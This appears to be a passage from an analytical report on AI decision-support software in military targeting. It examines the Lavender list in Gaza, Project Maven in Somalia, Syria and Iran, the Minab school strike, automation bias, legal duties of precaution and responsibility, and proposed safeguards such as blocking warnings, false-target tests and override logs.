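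If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, the program had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers said that its mistakes included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Many of them would be men, so the check that a target was male would not have caught them. The 10 per cent figure applies only to the list that staff sampled. If headquarters later lowered the score needed to mark someone, the share of mistakes would probably have risen. Nobody has published a second check of the error rate.

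Spending only 20 seconds on each name was probably a choice rather than a necessity. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At 20 minutes each, 60 people could review them in the same time, and a large army could surely have found 60 people. Reviewers would still not have had time to establish what a stranger does all day, but they might have noticed that two men shared a name.

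The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said its information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process" and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the military's own restrictions.

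The denial is difficult to reconcile with a public lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023 by a commander from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool, already used in 2021, that started from known Hamas members, ranked the people around them and applied a threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions. The military could reply that ranking someone is different from identifying him. The public evidence on whether analysts examined each name consists of anonymous officers' accounts on one side and a statement of the rules on the other. The rules require independent examination, but this does not show that analysts followed them, and there is no public count of the names they rejected.

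Later reporting has focused less on the software and more on the limits that commanders set. Abraham's sources had already said that the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on how broadly commanders defined a Hamas operative. They also said the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said it followed the law.

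Changing the limits on civilian deaths per strike can change the death toll even if the software stays the same. With a limit of 20, 100 strikes on junior militants could kill 2,000 bystanders without anyone breaking the rule, and with a limit of 5 they could kill 500. Better scores would have spared some wrongly marked men, but not the families who lived with correctly marked ones. If the reports are accurate, commanders' thresholds therefore seem to have mattered more than the software.

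### Somalia before and after Maven

Strike counts from before and after the software arrived are available for Somalia but not for Gaza. US forces in Somalia had been fighting insurgents, mainly the Islamist group al-Shabaab, for about a decade. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that they began using Project Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's book on the project.

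Shabibi's investigation, a joint project of The Intercept and the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, compares the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from the first two rows.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
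| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the extra strikes, and 19 to more deaths per strike. The rise in deaths per strike is weak evidence of a real change, because the difference between about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) and just over 30 of 153 (a little over one in five) could easily arise by chance.

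The larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, according to The Intercept (2020). This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Bot Mutiny adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm per strike, even without the software.

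The comparison is also unclear because the looser rules came into force about nine months before Maven. The "before" period therefore mixes about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Splitting the count at both March and December 2017 would be more informative. A jump in March would suggest that the rules mattered more, and a further jump after December would be consistent with the software having an effect. Even then, the numbers would be small, and the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI.

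Participants describe a weak review process. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes an analyst who said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". In Afghanistan, he said, a strike normally had to satisfy five conditions, such as the absence of civilians or a meeting between the target and a known fighter. In Africa the military lowered that standard, and he never worked out what the new one was. General Waldhauser, who led US forces in Africa, said the looser rules let them strike faster. By these accounts, reviewers lacked information and clear grounds for refusing a strike.

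The civilian death counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page on the whole campaign, estimates between 91 and 167 civilian deaths from its better-supported reports, whereas US forces have confirmed five. The minimum counts in the new comparison total 104 for four years alone, more than the lower estimate for the whole campaign. The comparison presumably includes reports that are weaker or were added later. Including them would have little effect on the trend if reporting was equally good in both periods, but closer attention to Somalia after 2017 could account for part of the rise.

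The figures therefore cannot show that Maven caused more deaths, but they also do not support the claim that such software protects civilians, which Palantir repeated when the reporters asked about Somalia. According to Manson, the first Maven models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those rates may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali footage. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, called the country "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, which suggests that mistakes there attracted less notice.

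Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's contribution is better known. In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. While most surveillance was on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies it as the vehicle in which Barakat, a farm labourer, was travelling home with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

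The US military rejected Barakat's account and never released the results of a second review. If the identification is right, the software was correct, since there was a vehicle on the road. That did not establish whether the vehicle was a threat, and observers who had not seen it before had little information of their own to check the alert against. They also had very little time, with soldiers on the ground nearby.

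### The pace of the Iran campaign

The war with Iran put far more targets through review at once. The United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, about one every 48 seconds. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 targets in the first days. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told senators that the United States had used 13,629 munitions by May, in testimony quoted by The Intercept (2026).

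The Decoder also writes that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck close to that number in the first 24 hours, but no published account establishes that these were the same targets. Many of the targets struck came from lists that predate the software, so the similar totals do not show that commanders attacked everything it proposed.

A strike every 48 seconds does not mean that each target received 48 seconds of attention, because many people work in parallel and much of the review happens beforehand. The time available for each target is

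minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each works) ÷ (targets × people who must look at each one)

If 1,000 targets each needed a final check by two people in the 48 hours before the war, and each reviewer worked for 24 of those hours, a team of 20 would have about 14 minutes per reviewer for each target, and a team of 100 would have 72. The actual number of reviewers is not public, but The New York Times (2026) reports that two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at commands like Cooper's. An analyst with an hour and a recent photograph could probably recognise a playground, but it would take longer to find that the photograph was seven years old and order a new one.

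The military also has little capacity to examine its strikes afterwards. An official told The Intercept that Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that this person was still working on the previous year's strikes in Yemen. Cooper told the senators that the 13,629 munitions had led to one active investigation of civilian casualties. Because hardly anyone is looking for errors, the single investigation is not evidence that errors are rare. Reviewers who never learn which of their approvals were wrong also cannot judge how far to trust the list.

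### How a school stayed on the target list

The one active investigation concerned the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. They also show that watchtowers had been removed and that the site had three public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink.

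The American target database still listed the building as military. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The tool was not connected to the official database, so the note never reached the commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and by 2020 the US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

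Staff reviewed the school several times, but nobody corrected its entry. In a letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) complains that the school "continued to be revalidated" and asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. Each validation would have looked like further confirmation to the next reviewer, but the repeated reviews added little if they all relied on the same record and old photographs.

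In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three sources, that the platform for developing targets had repeatedly displayed warnings that intelligence on sites in Iran needed rechecking. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that analysts could not update everything before the war. The warnings gave senior commanders one more chance to catch the mistake, but they went ahead anyway. Two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency", and Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) says the commanders did not want to hold up the target lists.

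These reports don't say how many targets carried a warning. If only a few dozen did, commanders could have set them aside for a day with little military disadvantage. If most of the old entries did, the warning on the school would not have stood out, and heeding all of them would have made the opening attack much smaller. That would have been a real military disadvantage, but commanders had the authority to postpone any of the strikes.

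Officers at Central Command then created the strike coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data, in which the agency's target code marked the school as military. US doctrine makes vetting by intelligence agencies optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it here. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Albergotti notes that reviewers making the final check would have had little reason to doubt the file unless they compared new photographs with old ones.

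The missiles hit as parents were hurrying to collect their children, according to Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security notes that they were Tomahawks, which only the United States was known to be using in the war. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike.

Sources differ on the number of dead. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iranian officials had earlier said that at least 175 people died. A Bloomberg investigation found more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than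 100, based on a public record of victims' names and ages. The lower figures for children may partly reflect how many deaths researchers could verify.

### Whether people or AI were to blame

Early accounts attributed the mistake to people. In March 2026, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was responsible, but that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and the mistake was a common human error in wartime. Sources in Albergotti's report said AI would probably not have made it. Software could have compared satellite images taken years apart, and an internet search would have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

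That argument shows only that software could have helped. The analyst did find the change in 2019, but recorded it in an unconnected tool, and nobody acted on it. An AI system that wrote its alert in the same tool would have had no more effect, and commanders who bypassed the warnings they had might have bypassed another. Some targeting experts now propose an automatic check against public maps, but the case for it depends on requiring somebody to resolve the alert before the target can move to the next stage.

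In September 2026 Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review, reported that the causes included excessive reliance on artificial intelligence, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan, summarising the investigation, writes that the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours.

The March and September accounts may both be right. The officials in March seem to have been asking whether a program had picked the school or mislabelled it, and the evidence suggests that people had done so years earlier. Relying too much on AI could instead mean that staff moved an old entry through Maven without the checks that analysts once made. The September account comes from people who had more time to investigate, though they are equally anonymous. It would be more convincing if they had explained what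 the software did with this target.

The investigation has moved slowly. Members of Congress say an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and the command then kept it. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews that might have helped other commanders avoid similar mistakes while the strikes continued. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the usual review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

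Some two dozen Democratic senators demanded the full report and an unclassified version by 20 July, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The Pentagon was still withholding the report in mid-October. It had been nearly finished for months, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It does not seem to have been published by early December.

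### Automation bias, bad data, haste or policy

Blaming a bad approval on automation bias requires some sign that the reviewer could have done better with the information, time and orders they had. The table applies this test to the reported failures. Its middle column is a judgement based on incomplete evidence.

| Reported failure | Most likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
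| Lavender marked people who were not militants | Bad data and a low threshold | The military denies that Lavender identifies militants |
| Officers approved names in about 20 seconds | Policy | How many would have looked longer if allowed |
| Civilian deaths rose in Somalia | Policy, through looser rules and more strikes | Whether Maven added to the rise |
| Forces attacked a vehicle that Maven had detected near Barisha | Haste | What the commander knew about the vehicle |
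| The Minab school remained in the database as a military site | Bad data | Why repeated reviews did not correct it |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Haste, by decision of senior commanders | How many targets carried warnings |
| Staff relied too much on AI before the Minab strike | Possibly automation bias, possibly policy on staffing | What Maven displayed and who relied on it |

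The commanders bypassed correct warnings from the platform, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. They seem to have known that the information was old and accepted the risk. Nothing in the reports suggests that they distrusted the alerts, so this was not algorithm aversion in the usual sense either. Training them to be more sceptical of computers would not have addressed their willingness to accept the risk.

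Automation bias is more plausible later in the targeting process. An officer using Maven to check the school may not have seen the warnings, which were in the platform for target development. A target that reaches the last column of a digital board looks as if other people have already checked it. If the officer had recent images but did not open them because nothing on the screen prompted it, that was an error of omission. If the only images were seven years old, the problem was again bad data.

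In Gaza, too, it is impossible to tell how much of the rapid approval came from trust in the software and how much from obedience, because officers had been ordered to accept the lists. One officer who used Lavender said they trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That was perhaps not a foolish reason to prefer the machine in October 2023, but automation bias could develop from the same attitude.

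Records of individual reviews could distinguish between these explanations. For the school, a log might show who opened the file in the last 48 hours, how long they looked at it, which images they viewed and whether the warning was on their screen. For Lavender, it would help to know whether officers who took longer rejected more names.

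## Legal duties, responsibility and safeguards

Logs of individual reviews would also help investigators apply the law of armed conflict, under which attackers are judged by what they knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they decided to attack. Four rules matter most for a ranked list: distinction, the presumption of civilian status when in doubt, proportionality and precaution. All four appear in the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept distinction, proportionality and precaution as binding customary law.

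### What a score can inform and what it cannot settle

The principle of distinction allows attackers to target only fighters, military objectives and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Suppose software ranks a garage owner third of 200 people because four known cell leaders phone him. That is a good reason to find out what he does for them. He could be a lawful target if he fits bombs to cars for their attacks, but not if he only changes their oil, and the score cannot show which he does.

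Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and a similar presumption protects schools, homes and places of worship. US officials long disputed that this was customary law, but under a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. If a program gives a man a score of 80 out of 100 for being a militant, and its scores are accurate on average, about 20 of every 100 people with that score are civilians. This helps staff decide how much more checking to do, but the law sets no percentage at which doubt ends. The score also describes everyone with a similar record, but the legal doubt is about this particular man, and a single conversation with his employer might remove it.

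An attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If a program ranks a radio station first on the day's target list and estimates that bombing it would kill four nearby civilians, the estimate is useful to the commander. The rank is less useful, because even a list of ten trivial targets has something in first place. Neither number determines whether four deaths would be excessive for destroying a transmitter that the enemy could replace by evening.

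The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Software can help with verification by sorting targets by the date of their latest photograph, so that analysts recheck a target last photographed nine years ago before one photographed last week. But it cannot determine whether waiting a day for a new photograph is feasible, because that depends on what the enemy could do in the meantime.

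### The quantification fallacy

Some critics attribute the misuse of scores to a general error called the quantification fallacy, the belief that putting a number on a question answers it. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for a commission on military AI, calls the underlying habits "quantification logics" and says they began well before AI. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the expected number of civilian deaths is below this value, officers may be able to approve a strike without asking a superior or taking further steps to ensure that it is legal.

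The law requires a separate judgement for each attack, which a fixed cut-off for expected civilian deaths cannot replace. With a cut-off of ten, a strike expected to kill nine civilians and one junior fighter could pass without further review, while a strike on a national command bunker expected to kill eleven civilians would go to a higher headquarters, even though the first strike is far more likely to be excessive relative to its military advantage.

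Dorsey also warns of anchoring, in which an early figure has too much influence on later judgement. A commander who starts from a program's estimate of three deaths may raise it only to four after hearing that a family has moved in next door, even if the family has seven members. Commanders who repeatedly follow such estimates may lose the ability to make their own.

The critique goes too far in places. Many programs produce probabilities, as the Bayesian tool COGNET did, although Dorsey writes that algorithmic data processing cannot accommodate uncertainty. Numbers also make a policy easier to examine. Because somebody had written a number down, journalists could report that Israeli commanders had accepted up to 20 civilian deaths per strike. An instruction to keep casualties "reasonable" would have hidden the same choice. Estimating harm is less of a danger than treating the estimate as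 the decision.

### Whether heavy reliance breaches the duty of precaution

Some lawyers and campaigners argue that a force which leans heavily on targeting software breaks the law even when its targets are lawful. The fullest recent version is Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks. Its reasoning amounts to this:

1. People who plan or approve an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
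2. Verifying it means judging whether the information is reliable, and the law leaves this judgement to people, who need time, training and information to make it.
3. People who rely heavily on software approve its recommendations without making that judgement, because they trust it too much, cannot see how it reached a result or have too little time.
4. A proper check was feasible. If time was short only because the attacker chose a faster method, the shortage is no excuse.
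5. The attacker has therefore not done everything feasible, whether or not any civilian comes to harm.

Commanders could argue that they have always relied on reports they cannot check themselves, and that trusting a program with a good record need not be any more negligent than trusting a scout with one. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, note that the law does not prohibit people from relying on automated tools for targeting judgements, although such reliance is widely accepted to have limits. The commanders' argument depends largely on whether the program has a good record. Human Rights Watch contends that armed forces are adopting such systems faster than anyone can test them, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to performance in another.

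Whether users stop judging for themselves is a factual question, and the experiments on cadets and civilians had very different results, so a court would need evidence about the particular headquarters.

The point about self-imposed haste is the strongest part of the argument, but it applies better to fixed targets than to immediate threats. If a missile launcher may fire within ten minutes, the attacker has to decide quickly. When the target is a building that has stood in the same place for 20 years, an attacker who chooses the day of the first strike can usually choose a later one.

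Good tools may also help a force meet its duty to take feasible precautions. Staff with 1,000 targets could not compare each one with recent photographs, business listings and public maps by hand in two days, but software might. If such a check is available and easy to run, failing to run it could breach that duty. The argument is therefore a sound objection to approving recommendations without a check that staff could have made, but not to using software.

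Human Rights Watch applied the duty to the Minab school in March 2026, after the first reports that US forces had used outdated data. In *Iran* (2026), its Washington director, Sarah Yager, called the strike a violation "that cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The organisation argued that US forces had a duty to verify that the building was military and clearly did not take all feasible precautions, reasoning that does not depend on AI. A war crime would also require a deliberate or reckless act.

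An honest mistake after a reasonable check would not be a violation, so in March the outdated data alone did not prove one. Later reports strengthened the case, since commanders had apparently bypassed warnings that intelligence on Iranian sites was old. Whether they were reckless depends largely on what those warnings contained. The case for recklessness would be much stronger against a commander who ordered the strike after reading that this building's use might have changed than against one who had seen the same general notice on hundreds of entries.

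### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

Blanchard and Bruun point out that decision-support software causes harm only if someone accepts its output and acts on it. In principle, this makes responsibility easier to assign than with an autonomous weapon. The state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whatever software they used, and owes reparation for violations. Individuals are responsible for their own acts, but several people usually handle a wrong recommendation.

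The officer who approves a strike is accountable for what they knew and what they should have checked. If the target file looked complete and the officer had only four minutes to review it, a prosecutor would struggle to prove recklessness.

Commanders often bear greater responsibility because they set the score at which software flags a person, the time for review and the rules for overriding a warning. They can also be criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing war crimes and did nothing to stop them. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

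The data owner, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency in the Minab case, may have made the original mistake. But an analyst who leaves a record out of date has not chosen to attack anyone, so discipline and a better database are more likely than a trial. The agency's failure is still attributable to the state.

Vendors are the hardest to hold legally responsible. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed claims by relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655, both against the government and against companies that had built the Aegis system. It may also be difficult to establish whose product was at fault. The Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn declaration from June 2026, quoted by Just Security, that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Palantir's Maven during strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran. A bad summary from one company's model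 could lead to a bad entry in another company's program.

People often escape blame even when software is not a factor. In August 2021 an American strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. The United States called it a tragic mistake, and the Pentagon punished nobody. An article in Lawfare cites that strike and argues that speculation about Claude's part in Minab misses the point, because the problem lies with the Defense Department, not the presence of AI in the process. The article is right about responsibility, but investigators still need to know what the software displayed to determine whether the person who approved a strike was careless or misled.

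### Rules on decision support

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that ranks selected targets by priority. A missile battery that ranks incoming threats therefore falls under the directive, but software that staff use to rank names or buildings, with no connection to a weapon, apparently does not.

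Lawmakers also seem to think the directive does not yet cover such software, since in June 2026 a House committee proposed that the Pentagon extend it to AI that supports or recommends decisions on force, including target development. An analyst at the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The existing safeguard may have weakened, because Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The memo evidently did not repeal the directive, since the House committee was still proposing to amend it five months later.

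The Senate's version of the annual defence bill goes further in some respects. Section 1647 covers military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would require realistic testing, a record of failures, and training that prepares staff to question or override a system's output. Commanders would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility", which the bill defines partly as the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force. That definition suits weapons better than target-ranking software, which uses no force that an officer could terminate. Just Security also finds that the proposals neglect AI's influence on target development and the speed of AI-assisted campaigns. Both chambers have to agree on one text, which usually happens in December or January, and none of this seems to have become law by early December 2026.

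The clearest international statement on over-reliance is in the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative. It calls on states to train those who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers decision-support systems, but it is not legally binding and does not specify what the training should contain.

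UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Conventional Weapons cover only autonomous weapons. In its statement to the September session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed a draft text that combines prohibitions with regulations. The Science Diplomat reported that on 21 November governments agreed to begin developing rules over the next two years but left open whether these would be binding.

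A separate set of informal UN exchanges in June 2026 dealt with military AI more broadly. There, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Such a broad ban would stop a program like Lavender, but it might also stop one that finds missile launchers in satellite images, and its effect on software that only warns of a nearby school is unclear. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for governments, all of which they consider defensible: adding decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, starting a new process for it, or taking no specific approach. Adding it to the existing talks risks delay, since governments have spent 13 years on the narrower subject.

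On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of US House members that cannot itself amend or approve bills, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. It lists nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing added pressure for rules but could not test the critics' claims against the military's own records.

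Any of these rules would need staff to enforce them. The Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth also cut the staff of the military's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent, Air Force Times reports, citing Politico.

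### Warnings that block approval

A warning about old data gives little protection if a hurried commander can dismiss it. The software could block a target from advancing until someone adds new evidence or a named senior officer accepts the risk in writing. No published trial shows how well this works for target lists. Minab is a reason to try it, but also shows how the design could fail. Staff had repeatedly revalidated the school, so software that dated the data from the last validation would have shown a recent date. The software has to date the data from the latest photograph or other independent evidence.

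Blocking targets whose photographs are older than the limit causes delay. If 300 of 1,000 targets are blocked and each needs two hours of an analyst's time, 50 analysts could clear them in a 12-hour shift, provided new photographs exist. A single limit for all targets would waste some of that effort, because a runway changes less than a building in a growing town. Exceptions for urgent targets are also necessary, but if officers used them every day, the block would in effect become a warning again.

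### Judging before seeing the score

Reviewers could record their own view of a target before seeing the software's score. Civilian experiments give this some support, although doctors who judged first sometimes kept their wrong answers. Comparing reviewers' first views with their final answers would also identify those who add nothing because they always change their answers to match the score.

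At 15 minutes per target, a first judgement on 200 targets takes 50 hours. Doing this for a random tenth of them would take five hours and would still show how often people and the software disagree. However, it would not identify a bomb-maker whom the software left off the list unless staff also reviewed a sample of people below the cut-off.

### False targets and logs of overrides

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes is to insert deliberate errors into the material they review. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A targeting staff could add invented entries, such as a barracks whose file contains a photograph of a playground, and count how many the reviewers reject.

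Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch false targets. If they catch 16 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. There seems to be no published evidence from military targeting, and a mistake in a test could be deadly if a false entry with real coordinates reached a weapon. Exercises with copies of old target lists avoid that danger, although reviewers who know it is an exercise may be more careful than usual. That drawback is modest compared with the harm of learning the catch rate from actual strikes.

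Logs of overrides take even less effort, because the software can record who accepted, changed or rejected each recommendation. Several of the Senate bills would require records or audits, but Just Security finds that few would require monitoring of civilian harm or over-reliance. A log can prevent errors only if someone reads it and compares the decisions with what later turned out to be true. If superiors use it to punish officers for rejecting correct recommendations but not for accepting wrong ones, officers will learn to agree with the software. A quota of rejections would also distort their decisions.

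### Training

Training is the most common proposal and probably the easiest to adopt. Military education may help explain why the West Point cadets did better than the public, but the study did not prove this. According to Just Security, the Senate bills give little guidance on what effective training would contain or how it should deal with automation bias. One of the bills, by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would first have the Pentagon study where AI improves or weakens people's performance, which seems sensible.

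Lectures on bias are unlikely to be enough to prevent over-reliance on the software. Officers could also practise on target lists that contain known errors and learn afterwards which ones they missed. Commanders need this practice as much as analysts do, because an analyst who questions a score still needs a commander who will allow time to check it.

### Software that looks for civilians

*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a tool demonstrated by Palantir that searches for schools, hospitals and homes near a proposed target. The user chooses the search radius, the data to search and how many checks to make during the targeting process. The data always include the military's global no-strike list. Because that list can be out of date, users can add other data, such as phone locations or recent photographs from social media. An optional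 AI program searches reports and images for further signs of civilians, which the user confirms or rejects.

This might have caught the school in Minab, but only if someone had chosen to search a source that included it. A search of only the old military database would have found nothing wrong. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Those checks could also identify a school only if someone chose to search a source that included it.

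The choice of radius also affects how staff treat the warning. Suppose a city has four schools or clinics per square kilometre, scattered at random. About 40 per cent of targets would have at least one within 200 metres, and 87 per cent would have one within 400 metres. Staff would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared as often as it would at 400 metres. If the radius were 200 metres, they might take the absence of a warning as proof that nobody lives there.

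The evidence for the tool is a vendor's demonstration, with no figures on lives saved or warnings missed. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula finds such tools very useful but thinks they would not apply in a war with China, when a force might face tens of thousands of targets a day. He also recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approval for a strike in Syria could take more than 45 days, which he blames on rules requiring certainty that no civilian would be harmed. A Defense Department official told the magazine that even a small reduction in harm would be worth considering in a large war. For fixed targets, the official's argument is stronger than Deptula's, because staff can run the search months before a war and repeat it shortly before the strike.
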